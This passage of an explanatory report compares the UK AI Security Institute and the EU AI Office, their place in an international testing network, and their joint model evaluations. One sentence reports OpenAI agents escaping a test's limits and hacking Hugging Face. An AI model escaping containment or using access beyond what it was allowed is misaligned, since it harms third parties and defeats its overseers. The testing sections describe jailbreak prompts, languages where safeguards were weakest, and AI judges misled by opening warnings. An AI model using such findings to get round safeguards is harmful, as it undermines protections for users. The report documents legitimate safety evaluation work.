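# Working ties between the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

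## What the two bodies are and how they differ

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the European AI Office are public bodies that study what advanced AI models can do and what harm they might cause. AISI is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests models, advises ministers and publishes part of its results, and it has no power to regulate anyone. The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their products. (The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the familiar cases.)

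The two bodies look at roughly the same models, most of them American. Their staff have met in an international network of government testing bodies, taken part in joint tests and drawn on the same reports. But British ministers rely on voluntary cooperation with developers, while the EU has passed a law. This raises the question of whether the technical staff agree more than the official positions suggest, and on what.

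### Origins and place in government

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later told The New York Times that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". That November he announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park; it took its present name in February 2025. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argues that governments cannot make good policy on AI until they understand it better. The institute was to gather evidence on the most advanced systems, including open-source ones, and to supply technical tools for governance and regulation in the UK and abroad, which makes a regulator such as the AI Office a natural user of its work.

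AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the summer of 2026. On 22 July the government announced that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI goes to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and the cabinet. A second announcement, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, specifies that responsibility passes to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that houses Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office. The government's web page for AISI now lists the Cabinet Office as its parent, but on 30 November 2026 AISI's own website still placed the institute in DSIT, in the footer under de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

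AISI answers to ministers, who can direct it with little formality. In the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), the responsible minister wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models wherever they come from, and that he had set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. Neither step required a change in the law. AISI's link to the prime minister has since become more direct. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. In November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about growing risks. He asked them to publish the letter and on the same day announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to the Prime Minister's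 Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Parliament's role is to ask questions. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. She was responding to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

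The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, as the OECD records in its catalogue of AI policies, some months before the AI Act entered into force that August. The office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, and its director is Lucilla Sioli. It is not an independent agency, and its powers legally belong to the Commission, which acts through it. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, a member of the Commission, answers questions about the office from members of the European Parliament. The EU's member states are represented on the AI Board, which advises on how to apply the Act, and a panel of independent scientists provides expertise.

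Unlike AISI, the AI Office also has the job of promoting AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. "AI Safety" does work resembling AISI's, and "Regulation and Compliance" handles the legal side. The other four deal with robotics, health, "societal good" and innovation policy. AISI's real counterpart is therefore the AI Safety unit plus the legal powers of Regulation and Compliance, and comparisons between the two whole bodies, especially of headcount, tend to mislead.

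### What each body may do

AISI tests models before their release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on companies' goodwill. Still, the New York Times reported in 2026 that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. When its testers break a safeguard, they tell the developer, who tries to fix the fault and reports back.

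It is less clear how much AISI knows about how models are made. The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create the top models, while AISI says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". These could both be true if developers describe their general methods but withhold details of particular models, though outsiders cannot check this.

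The government has shown little interest in making AISI a regulator. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. The government replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

The AI Office has been able to use its full powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require the provider to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover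 of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Sioli told members of the European Parliament that in extreme cases the Commission may also restrict a model's availability on the European market, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

These powers do not cover military uses of AI, which fall outside the Act, as Sioli noted at the same hearing. AISI, by contrast, routinely works with Britain's national security agencies. The office's remit may also expand into areas that have little to do with AISI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the "AI omnibus" (text held by the Council of the EU), that would give the AI Office oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms and search engines.

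| Function | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Building evaluations | Yes | Yes |
| Testing models | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, and it can demand access |
| Monitoring risks | Yes, for British and allied governments | Yes, and it classifies models that pose systemic risk |
| Demanding information from developers | No | Yes |
| Requiring changes to a model | No | Yes |
| Fines and market restrictions | No | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |

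("Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm that could come from the most capable general-purpose models.) The two bodies overlap in the scientific work listed in the top half of the table. Everything in the bottom half is enforcement, where AISI can at most persuade.

### Staff and money

Published headcounts for both bodies vary a good deal, mostly because they count different people at different times.

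The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives no total headcount. As of June 2026 it claimed more than 100 technical staff, and it mentions policy, operations and strategy teams without giving their size. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, which is so close to AISI's technical count that it probably refers to the same group. Press reports in August 2025 gave about 250, which makes sense only as a count of all staff. An older AISI page with the figure "over 30 technical staff" is still online.

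The AI Office had more than 125 staff as of May 2026, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, according to the Commission's own page. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports a slightly later parliamentary reply in which Virkkunen put the total at more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Coverage from May 2024, such as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, gave the same total as a planned figure. Between May 2024 and May 2026, an opinion piece in the European Business Review put the number at about 85, of whom only some 30 worked on carrying out the AI Act.

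The closest comparison is between AISI's 100-plus technical staff and the 40-plus people in the AI Office's safety unit. On those minimum figures, AISI has about two and a half times as many, and counting only the unit's technical staff would make the ratio larger. The AI Office has an obvious reason to borrow AISI's methods, because it must enforce the law with fewer people who can run the tests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

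AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, while the Commission's page on the AI Office gives no budget figure. AISI also lists more than £15 million in research grants and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Press reports give larger sums, £240 million in Mint and £360 million in The New York Times, which are hard to reconcile with £66 million unless they cover several years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October.

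### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. The New York Times described one AISI evaluation, a 32-step attack on a company's computer network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Testers give the model a goal and tools, let it work as an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out a task over many steps) and record how far it gets and how fast. In the spring of 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster than the human hacker would.

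The result depends heavily on the set-up. A model with poor instructions, missing tools or too little time may stall at step five and look harmless. Evaluators therefore use capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the test measures what the model can do at the level that matters for the test's purpose. Two competent teams can do this differently and get different scores for the same model. Evaluators also can't tell from a score alone how dangerous the model is, because a practice network may lack the defenders a real company employs, and somebody has to judge how much that matters.

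### Epistemic communities and three kinds of agreement

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for experts who influence policy across borders. In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, Peter Haas described such a community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy there requires. Its members share some values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy project. In an earlier study of the effort to clean up the Mediterranean, Haas argued that governments adopted stronger pollution controls where like-minded marine scientists had gained influence inside the administration, even though the states were often at odds.

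Under Haas's definition, scientists who merely use the same instruments do not form an epistemic community. They must also share a policy project, and it is doubtful that AISI and the AI Office do. It therefore helps to separate three meanings of "agreement".

Agreement in method means both bodies test in the same way, with similar tasks, similar elicitation and the same standards for a valid result. Agreement in findings means they reach the same conclusions about risks, such as whether a given model would give real help to an unskilled attacker. Agreement in decisions means they respond to the results in the same way.

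Two bodies can share a method and still reach different decisions, as US and European drug regulators did over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in June 2021, and that December the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusal. Both agencies regard randomised trials as the proper test of a drug, and both reviewed the same two large trials, only one of which pointed to a benefit at the high dose. The American agency accepted that the drug's removal of amyloid plaques from the brain was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, while the European committee thought that link unproven. The split therefore began in their findings, over what the removal of plaques meant, despite their shared method.

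Comparing the decisions of AISI and the AI Office is also harder because AISI cannot approve, refuse or fine. Suppose both ran the 32-step attack on one model and got identical scores. The AI Office might order the provider to strengthen its safeguards while AISI sent the provider a list of weaknesses. That difference would result from their legal powers and would not be evidence that their opinions differed. It is fairer to compare what the AI Office requires with what AISI advises, or with what British ministers do with that advice.

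Matching conclusions from the two bodies are much stronger evidence when each has done its own testing. If both rely on one developer's test report, or if one adopts the other's result, they will agree without two independent checks.

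## The international network from 2024 to 2026

AISI and the AI Office are both founding members of an international group of government bodies that test AI models. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). Staff of the two bodies have done much of their visible joint work through the Network.

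### From Seoul to Seoul

The plan for the Network dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, the successor to the Bletchley Park summit. Ten countries and the EU agreed the short *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and named some steps towards it, such as making technical methods compatible, building evaluations together and sharing information about models "as appropriate". In its press release, the UK government described the network as bringing together publicly backed institutes similar to its own. The EU announced that the AI Office would fill this role, rather than founding a new institute, according to *The Paris Summit*, an analysis by the European Policy Centre, a think tank.

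The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, at a meeting chaired by the American institute. They later held or scheduled five more meetings.

| Date | Place | Alongside | Main public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | San Francisco | No other event | Mission statement, statement on risk assessment, first joint test |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | Second joint test |
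| July 2025 | Vancouver | ICML, a machine-learning conference | Third joint test, research agenda on AI-generated content |
| December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS, an AI research conference | New name, UK as Coordinator |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | List of consensus areas, out shortly before the summit |
| July 2026 | Seoul | ICML | First written guidance |

The Indian meeting is the hardest to describe. AISI announced it in advance in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its post on the Seoul meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), refers back to the February list and mentions no result from India. Seoul seems to be the latest meeting, and no member appears to have announced another by the end of November 2026. AISI said that members would agree on further good practice after Seoul, particularly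 on AI agents.

### Members, tracks and rules

The network still has its original ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Kenya joined without having signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy signed but have no seat of their own, presumably because the EU represents them (although France has a seat as well). China attended the Seoul summit but did not join the commitments made there, according to the European Policy Centre. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, listed whether to admit China as an open design question, along with the role of companies, tiers of membership and a secretariat. Companies now attend some meetings as guests.

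In San Francisco the members divided their work into three tracks. One dealt with synthetic content (AI-generated images, text or sound), including ways to label it and to keep models from producing child sexual abuse material. The other two dealt with testing models and assessing risk. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, reported in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* that funding for research on synthetic content totaled more than $11 million. It lists the United States, Australia, South Korea and several non-government funders as sources of the money, but not Britain or the EU.

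The members also settled on four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing. Common interpretation is the most ambitious of these, because two bodies that read the same result in the same way are close to agreeing on their findings. Most of what the Network has published since then is about how to run tests. In *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), the European Commission looked forward to "complementary testing among network members", which would let them divide the work. That would suit the AI Office, which has a smaller testing staff.

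None of these texts is legally binding. The Seoul signatories expressed intentions, the mission statement sets up a "forum", and members keep the right to assess risks in line with their own domestic rules.

How the members take decisions is less clear. At the San Francisco meeting, the American hosts said that members still had to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet, and no voting rules seem to be public. In practice the members look for consensus and publish what they cannot settle. In San Diego, for example, participants disagreed about how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be, so AISI added the question to its list of open questions. This gives every member something close to a veto over common texts. Both the Trump administration's institute and the European Commission have therefore accepted the points that remain in those texts. This makes the points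 better evidence of agreement than a majority vote would be, but they also tend to be general.

### The joint statement on risk assessment

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) is the clearest case of the AI Office and the UK drafting something together. The European Commission described it as "coordinated by the EU AI Office with the UK". The statement lists no authors, and the American fact sheet credits the whole Network, so outsiders cannot tell which side wrote which passage.

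The members agreed on six properties that a risk assessment should have:

1. Actionable. The result should lead directly to proportionate measures against the risk, for instance because the assessors have set a threshold.
2. Transparent. Assessors should disclose methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial interests allow.
3. Comprehensive. They should use a variety of methods and connect what a model can do with the harm it might cause once people use it, including the effects of adoption at scale. Their estimates should rest on evidence and be falsifiable.
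4. Multistakeholder. Computer scientists should work with specialists in the risk concerned and with social scientists, and should take in the views of companies, governments and civil society.
5. Iterative. Assessors should repeat the exercise at regular intervals during development, before release and after it.
6. Reproducible. They should document their work well enough for an independent evaluator to repeat it.

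The first item is probably the most demanding. Suppose assessors decide beforehand that a model must not be able to guide a novice through a serious attack on a company's network. They can then design the test to check for that ability, and everyone knows in advance that a model which has it needs stronger safeguards. But the members wrote only that risk tolerance "can be defined in advance" and left open who should define it and how strictly. The statement is a fairly abstract agreement on method, so AISI and the AI Office could both follow all six points, test the same model and still disagree about whether its risk was acceptable.

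Later use of it is difficult to find. The Commission expected the members to take the work further before the Paris summit, and the American hosts wanted a "roadmap" for aligning risk assessments. When the Network published papers in Vancouver the following July, Australia's account listed a research agenda on AI-generated content and the results of the third joint test, but nothing on risk assessment. The consensus list of February 2026 repeats two of the six properties, transparency and reproducibility, but both are so commonly expected in science that this is weak evidence of influence.

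The members also seem to have become less sure about the role of "risk models", which are theories of how the thing an evaluator measures could lead to harm in the real world. In 2024 they wrote that estimates of risk should map to real-world harm. By early 2026 the AI Security Institute was listing "Should evaluations use 'risk models'?" as an open question, since some evaluations, such as those on public benchmarks, do not measure risk. The two positions are consistent, because the 2024 text concerned risk assessments and the later discussion concerned evaluations in general. But the change does suggest that the Network's attention had moved from judging danger to measuring capability. The AI Security Institute also singles out a NIST document on evaluation practice as the main forerunner of the July 2026 guidance, which suggests the same shift.

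### The split in Paris

The Network held its second meeting during the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. The summit covered much more than safety, including jobs, culture and public-interest uses of AI. Its political outcome was a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which Britain and the United States declined to sign.

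In December 2024 the EU member states authorised the Commission to negotiate the statement, and in January they discussed drafts with it at three meetings, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). On 6 February every delegation voted for the Commission to endorse the non-binding statement on behalf of the Union, as the Council of the European Union's *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2025) confirms. Italy reserved its position on joining one of the initiatives, for lack of detail.

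Those papers deal with procedure and contain almost no argument for signing. Emmanuel Macron, the host, made the political case. The German broadcaster DW reported that he told the summit he too wanted to cut red tape, but that regulation was necessary if people were to trust AI. Australia, another signatory and Network member, emphasised an inclusive approach to governance and the statement's continuity with Bletchley and Seoul.

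A spokesman for the prime minister said Britain had not signed the declaration because it "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. The government also thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little to address national security. In a letter to a fellow peer that July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the objections about governance and national security, but added that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity, at the summit.

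Britain's explanation did not convince everyone. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the declaration the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The obvious suspicion was that Britain had followed Washington, which had objected to the wording about inclusive and sustainable AI. The prime minister's spokesman denied this and said he was not aware of the American reasons. A day earlier, however, while the UK was still negotiating, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. The public evidence does not settle whether Britain followed Washington, but none of Britain's stated objections concerned how to test a model.

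### From "safety" to "security" in London

Three days after the summit closed, Kyle used a speech at the Munich Security Conference to rename the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. "We reject the doomsayers and the pessimists," he said, but added that Britain could not enjoy the benefits of AI unless it dealt with the risks (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

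His stated reason was that the new name better described the institute's subject, the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a written statement to Parliament on the AI Security Institute, Kyle also said that its work did not centre on those issues, which other parts of his department handled. He also promised to share the institute's research with allies.

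Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. This may well be accurate for existing projects, but the institute also gained the criminal misuse team, and the government announced closer work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the national security agencies. Writing for the UK government to Chi Onwurah's committee, Kyle said that the danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The worry about losing control of AI, which is what many researchers mean by "safety", thus remained, though a narrow idea of security might have excluded it.

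AISI continued its work in the Network. Undated slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, list the candidate topics for the third joint test as of spring 2025: multilingual tests of harmful content and bias, cybersecurity, and AI agents. By July the members had made it a test of agents with two strands. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported from Vancouver that Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity. Bias was no longer a headline topic, which fits AISI's new remit, although nothing public shows that AISI removed it. Both strands also fit the interests of any government whose firms were starting to use agents.

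The AI Office took part in the British side of the exercise. It was one of only three members that ran the agent evaluations in the cybersecurity strand, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Lucilla Sioli, the office's director, and Oliver Ilott, then AISI's director, attended the Vancouver meeting. The two bodies were running tests for the same study five months after their political superiors had disagreed in Paris. This is good evidence that the disagreement did not affect the technical work, though it would be stronger if the two sides had had reason to disagree about the subject of the tests.

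### The Network drops the word too

The Network's chair remained undecided from the Paris summit until July, according to the slides by Korea AISI, which also note the change of administration in Washington and AISI's new name. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would no longer be "limited by these standards", as quoted in Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. Two of the Network's most active members now had names without the word "safety", which had never been in the AI Office's name.

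In San Diego that December, the members also dropped "safety" from the Network's name. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name matches the group's priorities, since it wants the science of measurement to keep pace with AI. This official explanation is plausible, given how little the Network had done on risk assessment since 2024. But Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, treated the change as the latest in a series. A neutral name probably also made it easier for the Americans, who hosted the meeting, to stay in the Network. NIST removed "safety" from the name of its own AI consortium in May 2026, but that group still has teams for risks and for chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope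 and call for members*.

Britain became Network Coordinator at the same meeting. The title sounds more modest than chair, the one the United States had held, and no published text gives the Coordinator authority over other members. In practice, the Coordinator organises the Network's written work. AISI said in February 2026 that it would lead work later in the year to turn the members' shared lessons into detailed documentation. It also reports on the Network's meetings, and the first guidance document was ready by July. AISI referred to its role as Coordinator "in 2026", which may mean that the post rotates. Britain was a natural choice because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, other countries set up institutes like AISI "often with UK assistance".

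The members give different reasons for taking part. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of trust, which would help people and firms adopt AI. The Commission has spoken of "safe and trustworthy" development. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced the same list of good practice that AISI published on behalf of all the members. It says that CAISI's aims in the Network are to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests". In Haas's terms, these governments share standards for judging whether a test is valid, but they hardly share a policy project.

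### Dependence on Washington

Doubts about the Network's strength date from its beginning. A week after the San Francisco meeting, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, saw the first real signs of collaboration but wondered what the coming Trump administration would do with the American institute. He also asked whether Britain was backing away from requiring developers to hand over models for testing. The American institute survived with a new name and new instructions, and Britain still has no such requirement.

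American policy has since become less predictable. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two new Anthropic models, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such reversals undercut "global safety and governance". In September the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration relented in October. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the department that sends a delegate to the Network can also help to block the other delegates' access to American models.

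British ministers answer that cooperation is unavoidable and that they have other partners. Responding to the September request, the government said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had already promised in April to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, while insisting that this would not weaken the relationship with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Asked how long the American reversal would last, Narayan said more frankly that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

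The Network also has admirers outside government, including Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she calls it one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the AI summits and would like to link it to the UN's scientific panel on AI. Her praise is largely fair, since few other products of those summits have led to repeated joint work. That work also continued in the first half of 2025, while the choice of chair was unsettled.

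The network needs the United States more for some tasks than for others. Members can write guidance without anyone's permission, and they ran their first joint test on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released for download. They could continue this work if the United States left, but they would lose considerable expertise. By testing models that anyone can download, they would also learn little about the newest American ones, to which the 2026 restrictions applied.

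## Three joint tests of AI models, 2024 to 2025

Members of the Network ran three joint testing exercises between October 2024 and July 2025. In the pilot, three institutes scored the same model and compared their results. The language exercise, which the Network released in February 2025, mainly tested whether a model's safeguards hold outside English. The agent exercise, released that July, covered AI agents that might leak private data, help with fraud or break into computers.

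The AI Office's role grew over the three tests. There is no sign that it tested anything in the pilot, but it contributed analysis to the language exercise and first ran tests itself in the agent exercise. Developers had already released the models. The testers wanted to improve their methods and did not decide whether any model was safe.

| | Pilot | Language: safeguards | Language: cybersecurity | Agents: leaks and fraud | Agents: cybersecurity |
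|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Mistral Large | Two unnamed, plus two as judges | Two unnamed open models |
| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 40 hacking tasks, 13,000 prompts | 156 per language | 119 hacking tasks |
| Languages | English, and 14 languages on one benchmark | 10 | English, Japanese, Korean | 9 | Not varied |
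| Runs | Not stated | One | Ten | One | Ten |
| Scoring | Automatic | AI judge and human annotators | Members reviewed the logs | Two AI judges and human annotators | Share of attempts that succeed |
| Led by | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan | UK | Singapore | UK |
| Ran the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | UK | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | UK, AI Office, Australia |

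### The pilot: one model, three sets of scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024, and their technical staff met every week. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages. The testers knew that current models probably scored close to the maximum on the first two, but used them anyway because they were interested in the testing procedure.

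On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight solved examples and told it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. But the Singaporean team measured a score of 89.9 percent, the British team 94.8 and the American team 96.4. The teams exchanged code and logs and found that the scores differed because their programs extracted the answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed the model different amounts of text.

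Suppose the right answer is 18, and the model works towards it over several lines. If the length limit cuts the text off before the last line, or the scoring program picks up a number from the middle, the program records a mistake even though the model could solve the problem. After Singapore brought its settings into line, its score rose to 96.2 percent. If it used the full public test set of 1,319 questions, that gain of 6.3 points amounts to about 83 questions, with no change to the model. Britain remained 1.6 points below the United States. That is about twice the combined uncertainty of the two scores (√(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.8, if the published margins are standard errors), so a small real difference may have remained after the debugging.

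The teams deliberately ran SQuAD2.0 differently. They scored answers using F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains.

| Team | Instructions to the model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |

The American team had spent extra time improving its prompts, a simple form of capability elicitation. None of the three scores is wrong. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting. But if this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a threshold of 80, only the Americans would have reported that the model crossed it. The teams responded by reporting the spread of scores across several prompting strategies.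 They also discussed registering an experiment's design before running it.

Only the United States ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the Americans had written the worked examples in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

NIST named only the American, British and Singaporean institutes as leaders. Other Network members gave "input", and the AI Office may have been among them. In its notice on the San Francisco meeting, the European Commission credited the "prototype" of a joint test to AI safety institutes, and it did not claim a larger role for the AI Office at the time.

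### Safeguards in ten languages

The pilot had not settled how models respond to harmful requests in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the members began studying this with 699 prompts: 251 attempts at jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Members translated them into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Some languages got only part of the set.

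Singapore then ran the prompts on Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning relevant and of no help to someone planning harm. Native speakers also judged the responses, and their verdict overrode the model's when the two differed.

On average, 85.1 percent of responses were acceptable for one model and 73.7 percent for the other. (The two models are named, but not matched to their scores.) Overall, other languages scored at most about 10 to 15 percent below English. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, with only around 50 percent of responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. On privacy, English unexpectedly scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other.

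The AI judge was only moderately reliable. It disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5 percent of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu. Often, the judge gave too much weight to an opening warning when the response went on to give harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained the sample requirements and recommended legal advice. The AI judge accepted this, but the human annotator thought the response encouraged the test.

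People can also disagree about such cases, sometimes for good reasons. The Canadian annotators pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land" had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt about copying it no longer tested for a violation there. The prompt would still make sense in Britain and the EU, which protect works for 70 years after the author's death. Two teams with the same instructions can therefore grade the same response differently if they live under different laws. More detailed instructions would help only if the members first agreed on whose law to apply.

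Vij and colleagues report only one run per language, after repeated trial runs in English and Japanese gave similar results. Most languages also had few annotators. The averages are therefore rough, and the two models' scores in any single language are even rougher.

Britain led a smaller cybersecurity part. AISI tested Mistral Large on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts and on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, which it ran in two languages. The model had ten attempts at each prompt, and at each task in each language, with at most 100 messages per attempt. That gave 130,000 samples on the French benchmark and 800 on Cybench. The members fixed the prompts before they began and used Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software. This saved them much of the debugging that the pilot had needed. They published no success rates in their February 2025 summaries.

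Those summaries also differ on what the AI Office did. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' version for the Paris meeting, credits the European Commission, Australia, the United States and Singapore with "input and analysis" on the cybersecurity tests. In the same passage of the version on Singapore's website, dated 10 February, the Network mentions only the United States and Singapore. Perhaps the Commission's contribution came late, or somebody left it out. According to both versions, AISI ran the tests.

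The lists of contributors give another hint of the AI Office's role. They do not state employers, but after the lead institutes the names appear to be in alphabetical order by country. In the report on the agent exercise, four names appear between the Canadians and the French, where the European Commission would belong. The report by Vij and colleagues has no names in that position, although it lists the EU as a participant. The AI Office therefore probably had little to do with the work on safeguards, and its part in the language exercise seems to have been helping to interpret British results.

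Some of the people who developed the shared testing methods were not government staff. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists five outside groups whose researchers helped Australia, including the Gradient Institute and a university institute in Sydney.

### Agents that leak data or help with fraud

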